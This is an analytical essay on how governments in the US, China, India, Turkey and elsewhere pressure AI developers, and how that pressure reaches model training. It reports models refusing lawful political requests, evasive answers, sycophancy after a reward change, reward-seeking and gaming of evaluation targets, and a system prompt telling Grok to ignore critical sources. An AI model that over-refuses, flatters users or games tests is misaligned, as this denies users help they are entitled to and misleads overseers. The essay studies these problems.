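In the summer of 2026 the government also began to influence which models developers released to the public. Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safety limits, in Anthropic's new model Fable. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, Amazon's report eventually led to export controls on Anthropic. Export controls are legally binding restrictions on supplying a technology to foreigners, but the threat of them and the talks about what would satisfy officials are informal pressure.

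Officials and companies had not agreed how serious a jailbreak must be to justify the controls. A source told Axios that the government might not have needed them if a common scale of severity had existed. Without one, each developer had to guess how much resistance to jailbreaks was enough. Testers can find some jailbreak in nearly every model, so any developer had reason to think it might face similar controls.

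OpenAI negotiated with the government before the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "a very productive process". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, though Axios reported that both OpenAI's model and Anthropic's had received "nods" from the government. Both accounts can be true, because a company can wait until officials indicate that they won't object. If the officials never issue a decision, the company has nothing to challenge in court.

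In June, Trump signed an executive order on cybersecurity that required a framework for such reviews by 1 August. The administration says the order's provisions are voluntary. Trump had scrapped a Biden-era requirement, based on the Defense Production Act, that developers report their safety tests to the government, and he has not invoked the act himself. A developer could therefore decline to take part, but it would do so knowing what had happened with Fable, and with no assurance that officials would treat its next model as they treated a cooperative company's.

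These reviews bear more directly on training than the Pentagon's demand did. To make a model harder to jailbreak, a developer usually trains it to refuse more reliably or adds filters, and either change can also block some harmless requests. The same administration had punished Anthropic for restricting military use too much and then, within months, for not restricting public use enough. These positions are consistent if officials trust the military more than the public, but in both cases they were trying to influence a decision that Anthropic had regarded as its own.

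The reviews are also easier to defend, because a model that helps criminals break into computers is dangerous whatever its politics, and developers want to prevent such help too. But an official who can delay a release over a jailbreak could mention the model's answers about the president at the same meeting. No public evidence suggests that anyone has done so, but the talks are private.

Better inspection would make both disputes easier to settle. The government tells judges it can't see inside these products, but it has spent little on learning how. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, has an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the center needs $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan.

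### What other companies could learn

A company that watches a rival lose business can revise its estimate of how likely and how severe a penalty would be. Before 2026, an American developer might reasonably have thought that if it refused a contract term, it would lose only that contract. After February 2026, it had to consider losing every federal customer and the companies that supply them. Axios concluded that, with Fable "fresh in everyone's minds", AI companies needed to keep the government happy. Altman advised that "you really want to be confident in your safety claims", which could express fear of the government or prudence about a powerful product.

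Military contractors offer better evidence that companies were doing more than the government required. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department told Lin the ban still let contractors use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Yet after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Contractors have several similar tools to choose from, and replacing Claude may cost less than paying lawyers to keep military and civilian work separate.

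Developers could also draw a more encouraging lesson, since Anthropic won in one court and attracted customers who admired its refusal. But a start-up, unlike Anthropic, probably couldn't afford years of litigation.

It is much harder to draw conclusions about the companies that did not refuse. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's other suppliers had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. He was bargaining when he said this, but the claim may be true. The other companies may have agreed with the Pentagon, objected in private and then given in, or obtained protections in a different form. In a leaked message to employees, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater". OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken Anthropic's place, so his opinion is weak evidence of what it conceded.

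During its negotiations, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on the military before it publicly refused anything. If Hegseth had been satisfied with that, outsiders would probably never have heard about the concessions or the pressure behind them. Disputes tend to reach court when a company resists, so court records are poor evidence of how often companies give in. EFF supported Anthropic in court, but it wants Congress to set legal limits on how far the government may watch Americans, rather than have a few powerful people at the Pentagon and an AI company settle the question in "closed-door contract negotiations."

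## Control of market access: China, India and other states

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon and still sell Claude to other customers, but a developer cannot offer a chatbot to the Chinese public at all without the government's approval. The approval rules are binding law, but they omit so much detail that companies have to work out much of what is required by talking to officials, learning from competitors and guessing.

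A state that controls entry to its market has little reason to write its demands down. To punish a company, a government usually has to name the rule the company broke, and a court may disagree, but officials can simply withhold permission from a company that asks for it. They can ask for more changes without explaining what was wrong with the last ones, and each month of delay hurts the company far more than it hurts them. A company earns nothing from a chatbot that is waiting for its first approval, whereas an American broadcaster could stay on the air while it waited for the FCC to renew its licence.

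### What China's rules specify

China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect that August. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the main duties the measures impose. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before it opens to the public. The CAC counted 238 services that completed the filing in 2024.

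A technical standard specifies part of the assessment. China's cybersecurity standards committee published it in February 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Formally it is a recommendation, but regulators use it to judge applications. The 2024 text lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of core socialist values, and requires the developer to write at least 2,000 test questions covering them. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 questions. The developer also writes 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first set and no more than 5% of a sample from the second.

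These figures are precise, but they measure performance on questions that the standard doesn't supply.

| Stage | Written rule | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting training data | Avoid any source with more than 5% illegal or harmful content | Which accounts of an event count as harmful |
| Testing before launch | Minimum numbers of questions and pass rates | The questions, and what an acceptable answer contains |
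| Filing with the regulator | Which services must file | Why an application has stalled |
| Running the service | Screen out illegal content and retrain the model | Which new events have become sensitive |

Suppose a developer is preparing a model for a question about a 2022 street protest. The standard's list of risks includes undermining social stability, so the subject is dangerous. But the model could refuse, repeat the official account or give a brief factual answer, and the standard doesn't specify which of these would pass. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers what to do, made some guesses and passed on the second attempt, after several months.

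The rules can also conflict. *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025) points out that training data must be true, accurate and objective, but must not produce a model that harms China's image. Training on an accurate history of the famine that began in 1959 could easily produce such a model. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama add that Chinese officials and courts interpret terms such as "social order" and "social morality" broadly, which leaves them free to decide later what a company should have done.

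The CAC continues to supervise models after approving them. Its teams have audited models, focusing strongly on politically sensitive questions, according to a Carnegie Endowment account that Pan and Xu quote. From April to July 2025 the regulator ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology" and then published some of the results. It reported that BaiChuan, a developer, had stopped using questionable data sources and that 360, a security company, had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. Competitors could learn from these reports what the regulator wanted without being instructed themselves.

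Some of the resulting guesses look absurd. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suspect the cause was a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong. It seems unlikely that an official asked for that refusal. The standard's 5% ceiling on refusals of harmless questions should discourage such behavior, but a developer that writes its own list of these questions is unlikely to include one that its model refuses.

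### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu tested nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four of the models were Chinese and five were American (two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and three of OpenAI's GPT models). The questions came from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Pan and Xu held 100 conversations with each model, asking all the questions in random order each time.

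When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even excluding refusals. BaiChuan's averaged 172 characters.

Error rates varied more. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, but BaiChuan's and ChatGLM's were about 8%, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. Some wrong answers disputed the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. Others described internet regulation without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. One model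 described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

A developer could hardly have wanted that last answer. Language models often invent facts about people who rarely appear in their training data, and Chinese censors have spent years removing Liu's name from the web. The model may have lacked information about Liu rather than been trained to hide it. But if missing information explained most of the results, each model should have done much worse in Chinese than in English, since the censored text is mainly in Chinese. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

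Pan and Xu also considered whether Chinese companies build more cautious or less capable products for commercial reasons. They chose 30 less sensitive topics, which people in China can discuss or look up on Baidu's censored search engine. The gap between the two groups of models was much smaller on these topics, so general caution or poor technology can't account for all of the gap on sensitive ones.

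ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models and was the only one whose tested version came out before the Interim Measures took effect, which is another hint that regulation played a part. But ChatGLM also grew out of academic research, which may explain its openness, and one model isn't enough to separate the two explanations. Pan and Xu warn that their comparison doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. Regulation is still the most likely main cause, since the refusals are concentrated where the law threatens companies, but the evidence doesn't show how much written rules, informal instructions and guesswork each contributed. Most of the models date from 2023, so the exact refusal rates are mainly of historical interest.

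### Changing only the country

Chinese and American models differ in many ways besides the government their developers answer to, which weakens comparisons between them. Liu and colleagues faced this problem in September 2026, when they compared how often four Chinese and four American models refused harmful political requests and other requests of similar severity. The gap between the two groups was 18 percentage points larger for the political requests. But about a quarter of all the ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four gave a difference at least that large, and the difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

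Their better experiment compared each model with itself. They wrote 72 political requests on 18 topics, all for lawful and nonviolent activity, such as help with a petition. Each request had three versions, identical except for the names of two cities and the word for the government, for 216 prompts in all. One version was set in China, another in a foreign democracy and the third in an invented place. They gave the prompts to ten models, including four large Chinese ones: ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi.

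In English, the four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28% of those set in an invented place. The 62-point gap between China and the foreign democracy can't come from the difficulty of the task or the models' general caution, because neither changed. Kimi, for example, gave a user in a Canadian city a practical plan for organising a petition. When the researchers changed the city names to Chinese ones, it refused and recommended official channels.

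The researchers also varied whether the user wanted only to express an opinion or to recruit or organise people. The Chinese models refused 33% of requests to express an opinion and 60% of requests to recruit or organise. Opposition to the government had a smaller effect, raising the refusal rate by 15 percentage points, compared with 27 for recruiting or organising.

The models refused 54% of requests to organise people in the government's favour, compared with 24% of requests to express a pro-government opinion. Organising in general doesn't explain the gap, since it raised refusals by only 8 percentage points on comparable non-political tasks. One possible explanation is that people who can gather without permission to support the government can also gather to oppose it. Political scientists who examined deleted Chinese social media posts in the early 2010s found that censors often tolerated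 harsh criticism but removed posts that might bring people together, whatever their politics.

In Chinese, organising had almost the same effect, at 29 points, but the gap between China and the foreign country shrank to about 20 points. About 23% of the Chinese answers avoided the task without openly refusing it, for example by sending the user to an official complaints office, compared with 2% of the English answers. Counting only refusals therefore overstates how helpful the models were in Chinese. When evasions were counted as refusals, the Chinese-language gap widened again but remained smaller than in English.

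### Why developers may be stricter than the censors

The Chinese models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. This figure covers all three settings, so the rate for criticism of China's own government was probably higher. If the state's censors tolerate much of this criticism, the developers are restricting more than the state does.

Chinese developers have good reason to restrict criticism more than the government itself would. Criticism helps the government find corrupt local officials and unpopular policies before people protest, but a developer gets none of that benefit. If its model helps a user write a complaint about a mayor, the company gains one satisfied customer but may have to answer to the regulator if the complaint spreads. Liu and colleagues connect this with collateral censorship. Chinese social media firms faced the same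 penalties but needed lively arguments to keep people reading, whereas a chatbot company can sell help with homework and code without them.

The models' refusals don't come from confusing criticism with organising. The researchers asked the same Chinese models to classify the requests without carrying them out. Three of the four classified every request, and they correctly labelled 95% of the mild criticism as posing no risk of mobilisation. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify some requests, all of them about organising people in China.

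Other explanations are possible. Training a model to avoid violence or harassment may have led it to avoid anything that resembles conflict, or its training data may have contained too little criticism of Chinese officials for it to treat the subject as normal. Neither explains why changing two city names matters so much, unless the model has also learned that China is a special case. The comparison with the censors is weaker than the experiment. It relies on research into social media from more than a decade ago, and Chinese censorship has since become stricter, so today's censors might delete some of the criticism that the models refused to write.

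### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

Evasive answers are harder to detect than refusals. One way to look for them in DeepSeek's R1 model is to compare its answers with its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which users can read. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, made this comparison on 646 topics from China Digital Times, a website that preserves material the Chinese authorities have suppressed. They asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each topic.

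Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced no answer. For four, the service returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", and for the other eight it returned a blank. On another 72 topics (about 11%), the model's reasoning mentioned the subject, but its answer contained none of the words in the question. This happened most often with topics about the legal system, politics and history. It never happened with the 20 comparison topics, such as the Maui wildfires and the death of Elizabeth II.

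These figures are not directly comparable with Pan and Xu's finding that DeepSeek refused about 36% of questions, because the two studies asked different questions and counted refusals differently. Pan and Xu counted short apologies as refusals, whereas Qiu and colleagues put only errors and blanks in their strictest category.

To find out what R1's answers left out, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated its reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's answers omitted words such as "transparency" and "government" more often than V3's replies did. They also made more use of "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. This part of the study is weak, because "innovation" is common in business writing everywhere and two models may choose different words for reasons other than censorship. V3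 also came from the same company, so the comparison could miss any tendencies that DeepSeek had trained into both models.

The answers that omitted the subject entirely are better evidence, because they show that R1 could produce relevant text and that something then kept it out of the reply. The cause could have been the model's own training or a separate filter in DeepSeek's service, and the study's results are consistent with either.

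### India's complaint about Gemini

India had no law requiring approval for AI models when Google's Gemini offended its government, but for two weeks the government came close to acting as if there were one. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies that way. Jotup's *AI chatbots refuse to produce ‘controversial’ output* recounts that India confronted Google over the answer. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister for information technology, wrote on X that the reply violated India's rules for online intermediaries and several provisions of its criminal code.

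Google didn't defend the answer. It said that it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini might be unreliable on current events and politics. Chandrasekhar replied that being unreliable did not exempt a company from the law. Google's position was awkward because Gemini's claim that "some experts have called him a fascist" was about what experts had said, and it was true.

On 1 March the ministry issued an advisory to online platforms. It told them to get the government's explicit permission before offering the public any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested, and to make sure their models did not threaten the integrity of elections. A general election was a few weeks away. Start-ups protested, and Chandrasekhar said the advisory applied only to large platforms. Lawyers questioned whether the ministry had the power to require permission. On 15 March the ministry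 replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label unreliable models.

The first advisory was a small version of China's system, with even fewer written rules. Every language model is unreliable about something, so officials could have required companies to seek permission for almost any model, and the advisory gave no criteria for granting it. The ministry's retreat shows that companies in a democracy can push back. But after the ministry withdrew the requirement, Google still knew about the complaint that had preceded it.

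On 12 March, between the two advisories, Google announced that it had begun restricting Gemini's answers to election questions in India. It had said in December 2023, two months before the government's complaint, that it would restrict such answers during the 2024 elections. The complaint therefore can't have been the origin of the policy, but the timing suggests that it may have made the restrictions stricter or brought them forward. The correction of the answer about Modi is a much clearer response to the government, because Google made it within days of a minister's accusation and said that it was addressing that problem.

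*That Violates My Policies*, a 2025 comparison of six jurisdictions by The Future of Free Speech, ranked India fifth for its protection of speech involving AI, ahead only of China. It attributed part of the risk to selective enforcement of laws that India had written for other purposes. A company operating under such laws can't tell from reading them which answers will get it into trouble, though the Modi case is one reliable indication.

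### Old speech laws in Turkey and elsewhere

Turkey used existing law more forcefully. In July 2025 Grok answered users on X with vulgar insults to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation, and a court blocked access to some of the posts. Insulting the president can carry four years in prison in Turkey.

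The Turkish authorities did not need an AI law for this. Mondaq's *Regulating AI Speech in Turkey* explains that they treated Grok's replies as ordinary published content, which people could quote and share, even though a machine had written them. The country's rules on blocking websites also let officials act quickly. Treating replies as published content fits Grok particularly well because it replies in public. Prosecutors may find this harder to do with an answer that only one user sees, though the user can post a screenshot, as happened with Gemini in India.

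xAI could tell from the block that Turkey would not tolerate vulgar insults, but it could only guess how far the objection went. Turkey has also applied its law on insulting the president to people who shared mild jokes, so a cautious developer might train its model to avoid criticising Erdoğan altogether. It is unknown whether xAI did anything like this. The company deleted posts and changed Grok's instructions that week, but it would have had to act even if Turkey had done nothing, because Grok was also praising Hitler.

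Turkey's use of old laws is typical. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, extended its work in 2026, and its two surveys together cover 12 countries and regions. Calvet-Bademunt, who worked on both, reports that governments often control what models can say through existing rules, such as those on national security or propaganda against the state. This can be worse for a company than a new AI law, because a prosecutor can apply an old law to a chatbot immediately, while a new one usually comes with a consultation, definitions and a start date.

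Other governments have threatened access more directly. Russian officials proposed legislation to restrict or ban foreign AI models, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #9* (2026). Such a proposal can influence foreign developers that still care about the Russian market, even before anyone votes on it. Brazil, a democracy, carried out this kind of threat in 2024, when it temporarily blocked X for refusing to ban accounts that the authorities accused of spreading election misinformation. That dispute was about a social network, but any company that runs a chatbot in Brazil could see that it too might be blocked for defying the courts.

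Officials can also influence models just by issuing a public warning. In October 2025, shortly before a national election, the Dutch data protection authority reported that chatbots gave biased voting advice, sending a disproportionate number of users to the same two parties. It told voters not to rely on them. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025), in *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"*, compare this with the American campaign for neutral models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Dutch regulator, which had tested the chatbots and found a fault that would matter whichever parties benefited. But the easiest way for a developer to satisfy the regulator is to make its model decline questions about voting, including those it could answer well.

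### How one state's demand reaches other countries

How a developer meets a government's demand determines which users are affected. If it filters its service in one country, users elsewhere see no change. If it trains the model to refuse, the refusal becomes part of the weights and applies wherever the model is used. Training in the refusal is often cheaper for a company that maintains one model for the whole world. Many technology companies also apply the same policies everywhere, as Calvet-Bademunt points out, so an American voter's chatbot may follow limits that a foreign government wanted.

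Chinese models make this problem larger because developers abroad can download many of them for free. Suppose a company in Kenya builds a homework app on a DeepSeek model and runs it on its own computers. The "Content Exists Risk" message would disappear, because it comes from DeepSeek's own service, but any reluctance to discuss Chinese protests that the model learned in training would remain. The pupils might never learn which model the app uses, and the company might not know about the reluctance. The company could retrain the model to remove the reluctance, but it has little reason to look for it when its customers want help with algebra.

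Liu and colleagues can't say how much of the behavior they measured comes from the models' weights. But in their tests, two smaller models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama and an older Qwen, together refused 37% of the requests set in China and 22% of those set elsewhere.

The four American models in the study also treated China differently, refusing 23% of the requests set there and almost none of the identical requests set elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so fear of losing that market is a poor explanation. The developers may have trained the models to protect users, because helping someone organise a petition in Shanghai could put that person in danger. The models may also have learned from their training text that people avoid the subject of Chinese politics. In either case, a user in Shanghai gets less help because of the Chinese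 government's conduct, even if no official asked for this.

Sometimes a model cites a foreign law when it refuses a request. When the Oversight Board asked Gemini for a flyer against the king of Thailand, Gemini declined and mentioned the country's ban on insulting the monarchy. A model that has learned to follow this law may also follow it for users outside Thailand, where it does not apply.

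## How an outside expectation becomes trained behaviour

Suppose a White House aide complains, at a meeting with the policy chief of an American AI company, that the company's chatbot is hard on the president. The aide doesn't ask for anything, but the policy chief later tells colleagues that answers about the president should be less negative. A developer could act on such an expectation at seven points between choosing the training text and showing a user the answer. The times below are rough estimates for a large developer.

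| Point of entry | Who acts | Time to take effect | Spread to other topics | In downloaded weights? | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Data researchers | Months | Wide and hard to predict | Yes | Filter code, lists of excluded sites |
| Behaviour specification | Policy and research staff | Weeks | As wide as the wording | Yes, if staff train on it | Dated versions, if published |
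| Rater instructions | Managers of raters | Weeks | Every topic the rule covers | Yes, through the ratings | Old and new guidelines |
| Preference data | Raters, or a model in their place | Weeks | Often beyond the rated topic | Yes | Stored ratings |
| Evaluation target | Managers who approve releases | One release | Anything that improves the score | Yes, if staff train to meet it | Test questions, past scores |
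| System prompt | Product staff | Minutes | Usually limited | No | Edit history |
| Output filter | Safety engineers | Hours or days | Any answer that matches | No | Logs of blocked answers |

*Position*, a paper by Ball and Hackemann (2026) for the machine-learning conference ICML, ranks the methods in much the same way. Changing the training text takes the most money and skill and has the deepest effect, while rewriting a system prompt takes almost none and has the shallowest. A company that wanted to calm an official by next week would probably change the prompt, but one that expected the same complaint for four years would have more reason to change the training.

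### Choosing the training text

Before they train a model, researchers remove duplicates, pornography and badly written pages from its training data. They may block particular words or websites, or use a classifier, a separate program that scores each page. To make the model gentler about the president, they could set the classifier to discard more "inflammatory" political writing, without removing his critics by name. If his critics wrote more angrily than his supporters, the training data would then contain less criticism of him, but also fewer angry attacks on everyone else.

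Filtering the training text is a poor way to do what the policy chief wants, because it is slow and expensive and can't remove a man who is in the news every day. It works better against an obscure event. Ball and Hackemann point out that a model can't describe something missing from its training text unless later training or the user supplies it. They cite a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese companies begin by filtering out "problematic" information and compiling a set of keywords.

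### An instruction to avoid controversy

The developer could add a sentence to its behaviour specification, such as "Discuss political leaders respectfully and avoid needless controversy." With some training methods, that edit can change the model without any human raters, and it takes much less work than collecting new ratings. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", a model criticises and revises answers according to written principles, and the developer trains on the resulting preferences. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" teaches a model to reason about written policies before it answers.

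If people rate the replies, staff turn the sentence into instructions for them. For a question about the president's tariffs, a rater might have to choose between "Most economists in the survey said the tariffs had raised prices" and "Economists have debated how the tariffs affected prices." Both are true, but a rater who has to avoid controversy will probably choose the second, although it tells the user less. Neither the rater nor the manager who wrote the instruction needs to know about the aide.

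The instruction is likely to help the president more than the leader of the opposition, although it sounds neutral because it would soften answers about both. A president makes more decisions that people can criticise, and the people who object to the criticism include officials who can make trouble for the company. A rater who tries to guess which answer would cause a row may well think of those officials first.

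The closest public example comes from Apple. Politico obtained two sets of instructions for people who rated the answers of Apple's AI, one used from 2024 and one issued in March 2025, two months after Trump took office. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, the new version added diversity policies, elections, vaccines and disputed places such as Gaza and Taiwan to a list of sensitive topics, and dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". MobileSyrup's *How Apple has trained its AI to respond to Trump’s nonsense* (2025) adds that mentions of Trump rose from three to 11. Both versions discussed a user asking why Trump supporters are "so radical". The old one treated the question as possible discrimination by political affiliation, while the new one told raters to scrutinise the word "radical" because it might seem inflammatory.

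Apple said it was "completely false" that it had shifted its approach, but it didn't deny the specific edits. Transperfect, the contractor whose staff in Barcelona did the rating, said it had received more than 70 updates in a year and that none had changed any policy. With so many updates, some were bound to follow the inauguration. Apple had also issued versions of its guidelines for ranking answers in September and November 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025). Adding Kashmir and Crimea suggests general caution more than a wish to please Trump. Dropping "systemic racism" while the administration was campaigning against diversity policies is harder to explain that way. But Politico found no change in how the model should ultimately behave towards Trump, so the documents are evidence that Apple wanted its raters to be more careful,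 not that it wanted gentler answers about him.

xAI's instructions were more openly political. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* reports that the company told its raters to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". They were carrying out Elon Musk's vision for Grok, so the documents show how one powerful person's wishes can reach raters, but they aren't evidence of government pressure.

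### What a shift in the ratings does to the model

Suppose raters comparing a softer and a harsher answer about the president chose each half the time before the new instruction, and chose the softer one 70% of the time afterwards. The result would have changed in only one comparison in five.

The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a number, its reward, which should be higher for answers that raters prefer. Developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two rewards determines how often raters choose one answer over the other. If p is the share of comparisons that the softer answer wins, then

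reward gap = ln(p / (1 − p)).

When raters are evenly split, the gap is ln(1) = 0. At 70/30 it is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

The developer then trains the chatbot to earn higher rewards, but subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model, so that it doesn't forget how to write normally in pursuit of a high score. The strength of this penalty, β, is a number the developer chooses. The best compromise between reward and penalty is

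new odds of the softer answer = old odds × e^(reward gap / β).

With β = 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of e^(0.85/0.5), which is (7/3)² or about 5.4. If the original model gave the softer answer 20% of the time, its odds were 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The new odds are 0.25 × (7/3)² ≈ 1.36, so the softer answer now appears 1.36/2.36 or about 58% of the time.

The result depends heavily on β. The softer answer appears about 37% of the time with a stronger penalty of 1, and about 88% of the time with a weaker penalty of 0.25. At 0.25, the chatbot gives the softer answer more often than the raters preferred it, because training rewards the likely winner of each comparison rather than reproducing the raters' disagreements.

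The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly, that training reaches the best compromise, and that nothing else about the answers affects their reward. In a real system, a reward for accuracy might favour the harsher answer, but adding a new reward can weaken existing ones. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and similar changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A reward for softness could likewise weaken a reward for accuracy, even if nobody at the company meant to give accuracy less weight.

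### When a test becomes a target

The developer might also write a test to find out whether the policy chief is right. Staff collect 500 questions about politicians, and another model marks each answer as negative or not. Suppose 40% of the answers about the president are negative, compared with 25% of those about the opposition leader. The difference could come from bias or from the president having done more that went wrong, and the test can't show which because it measures only tone.

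A test of political balance does little harm as long as the developer treats the result as a reason to read the model's answers. It becomes a target if managers decide that no model may be released until the gap between the two sides is below five points. Staff can then pick whichever version has the smallest gap, train on questions like those in the test, or use the grader's marks as a reward. The model may pass by leaving out a court case the president lost, or by becoming harsher about the opposition. The company's records would show only that the model had become more balanced. The political tests that American developers have published could become targets too, although outsiders who have the prompts can write new ones and check whether the balance holds.

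China has gone furthest in turning tests into targets for developers. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that the regulator requires developers to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the questions to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. These numbers are at least ten times the minimums in the published standard, so companies may be preparing far more than it requires. A developer that has to pass such a test and already has the questions has an obvious reason to train on them.

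A model might even act on what it believes graders favour when that behaviour has never been rewarded. Researchers writing on OpenAI's alignment blog test for this "reward-seeking" by training a model to believe that graders favour something, such as a particular style of code, and checking whether its behaviour changes. They note that a change could also mean the model believes users want it. A reward-seeking model that had read many news stories about companies trying to please the president could soften its answers about him without being told to, but this is speculation.

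### How far a narrow change spreads

The policy chief wanted to change answers about one person, but training often changes answers on other subjects too. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on right-leaning answers to 200 economics questions, and another on left-leaning answers to the same questions. The answers were sober and defensible, and mentioned no parties or politicians. They then asked both copies about subjects outside the training data, such as criminal justice and the environment, and had another model place each answer on a political scale from 0 to 1. On average, the first copy had moved 0.19 to the right and the second 0.17 to the left. Training on just 50 answers about workplace policy, written like a human resources consultant's advice on diversity, moved the model 0.15 to the left.

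Even training on answers that the researchers had written to be balanced moved the model somewhat to the right. A developer that asks for neutral answers may therefore still shift its model's politics, depending on where the model stood before. The models' scores on a mathematics test barely changed, so a company that checked only for lost ability would have missed the shift.

Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples in the original model's system prompt. This changed the model's answers on economics nearly as much as training did, but it usually had a much smaller effect on other subjects. A new system prompt is therefore less likely than new training to change answers on subjects nobody had in mind.

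A large developer would probably see less spread than these experiments did, because it mixes political examples with much other material. When the researchers added an equal amount of ordinary chatbot data, the leftward shift fell by about half and the rightward shift mostly disappeared. The effect was also much smaller in Google's Gemma model. The direction of the shift isn't always predictable. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) found that training a model to support either coastal or southern sports teams changed its answers to nine political questions, but neither version became clearly more liberal or conservative. Training a model to go easy on the president might also make it gentler about governors and foreign leaders, or it might change behaviour that nobody thought to test.

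Habits trained in one setting can also spread to others in commercial models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traced its models' increasing use of goblin metaphors to ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In training that personality, the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors involving creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the personality produced only 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins, and a feedback loop in training carried the habit into other settings. OpenAI could find the cause because it had the records and employees had noticed the goblins, but a slightly kinder tone about the president would be much harder to notice.

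### System prompts and filters

In February 2025, about a month after Trump took office, users of Grok found a line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". This instruction closely resembles the invented company's request. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that Musk was not involved. The company removed the line after users complained.

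If Babuschkin's account is right, one employee could change what a major chatbot said about the president without an official, an executive or a colleague asking for it. The employee may have been guessing what Musk wanted, since Musk owned the company and was working for Trump. Users could catch the change because xAI let them read the prompt. If xAI had kept the prompt secret, they would have seen only that Grok no longer cited certain articles.

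*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a later instruction, from July 2025, that named no politician but told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Because journalists produce much of the criticism of any president, a model that discounts their views may describe whoever holds the office more favourably. System prompts can also have wider effects. Ball and Hackemann connect Grok's praise of Hitler that month with another new instruction, to be more "politically incorrect".

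An output filter is a cruder tool for making answers less negative, because it blocks an answer instead of rewriting it. Financial Times journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had blocked it. A user who sees this knows that something removed the answer. The developer can remove a filter or a system prompt as quickly as it added one.

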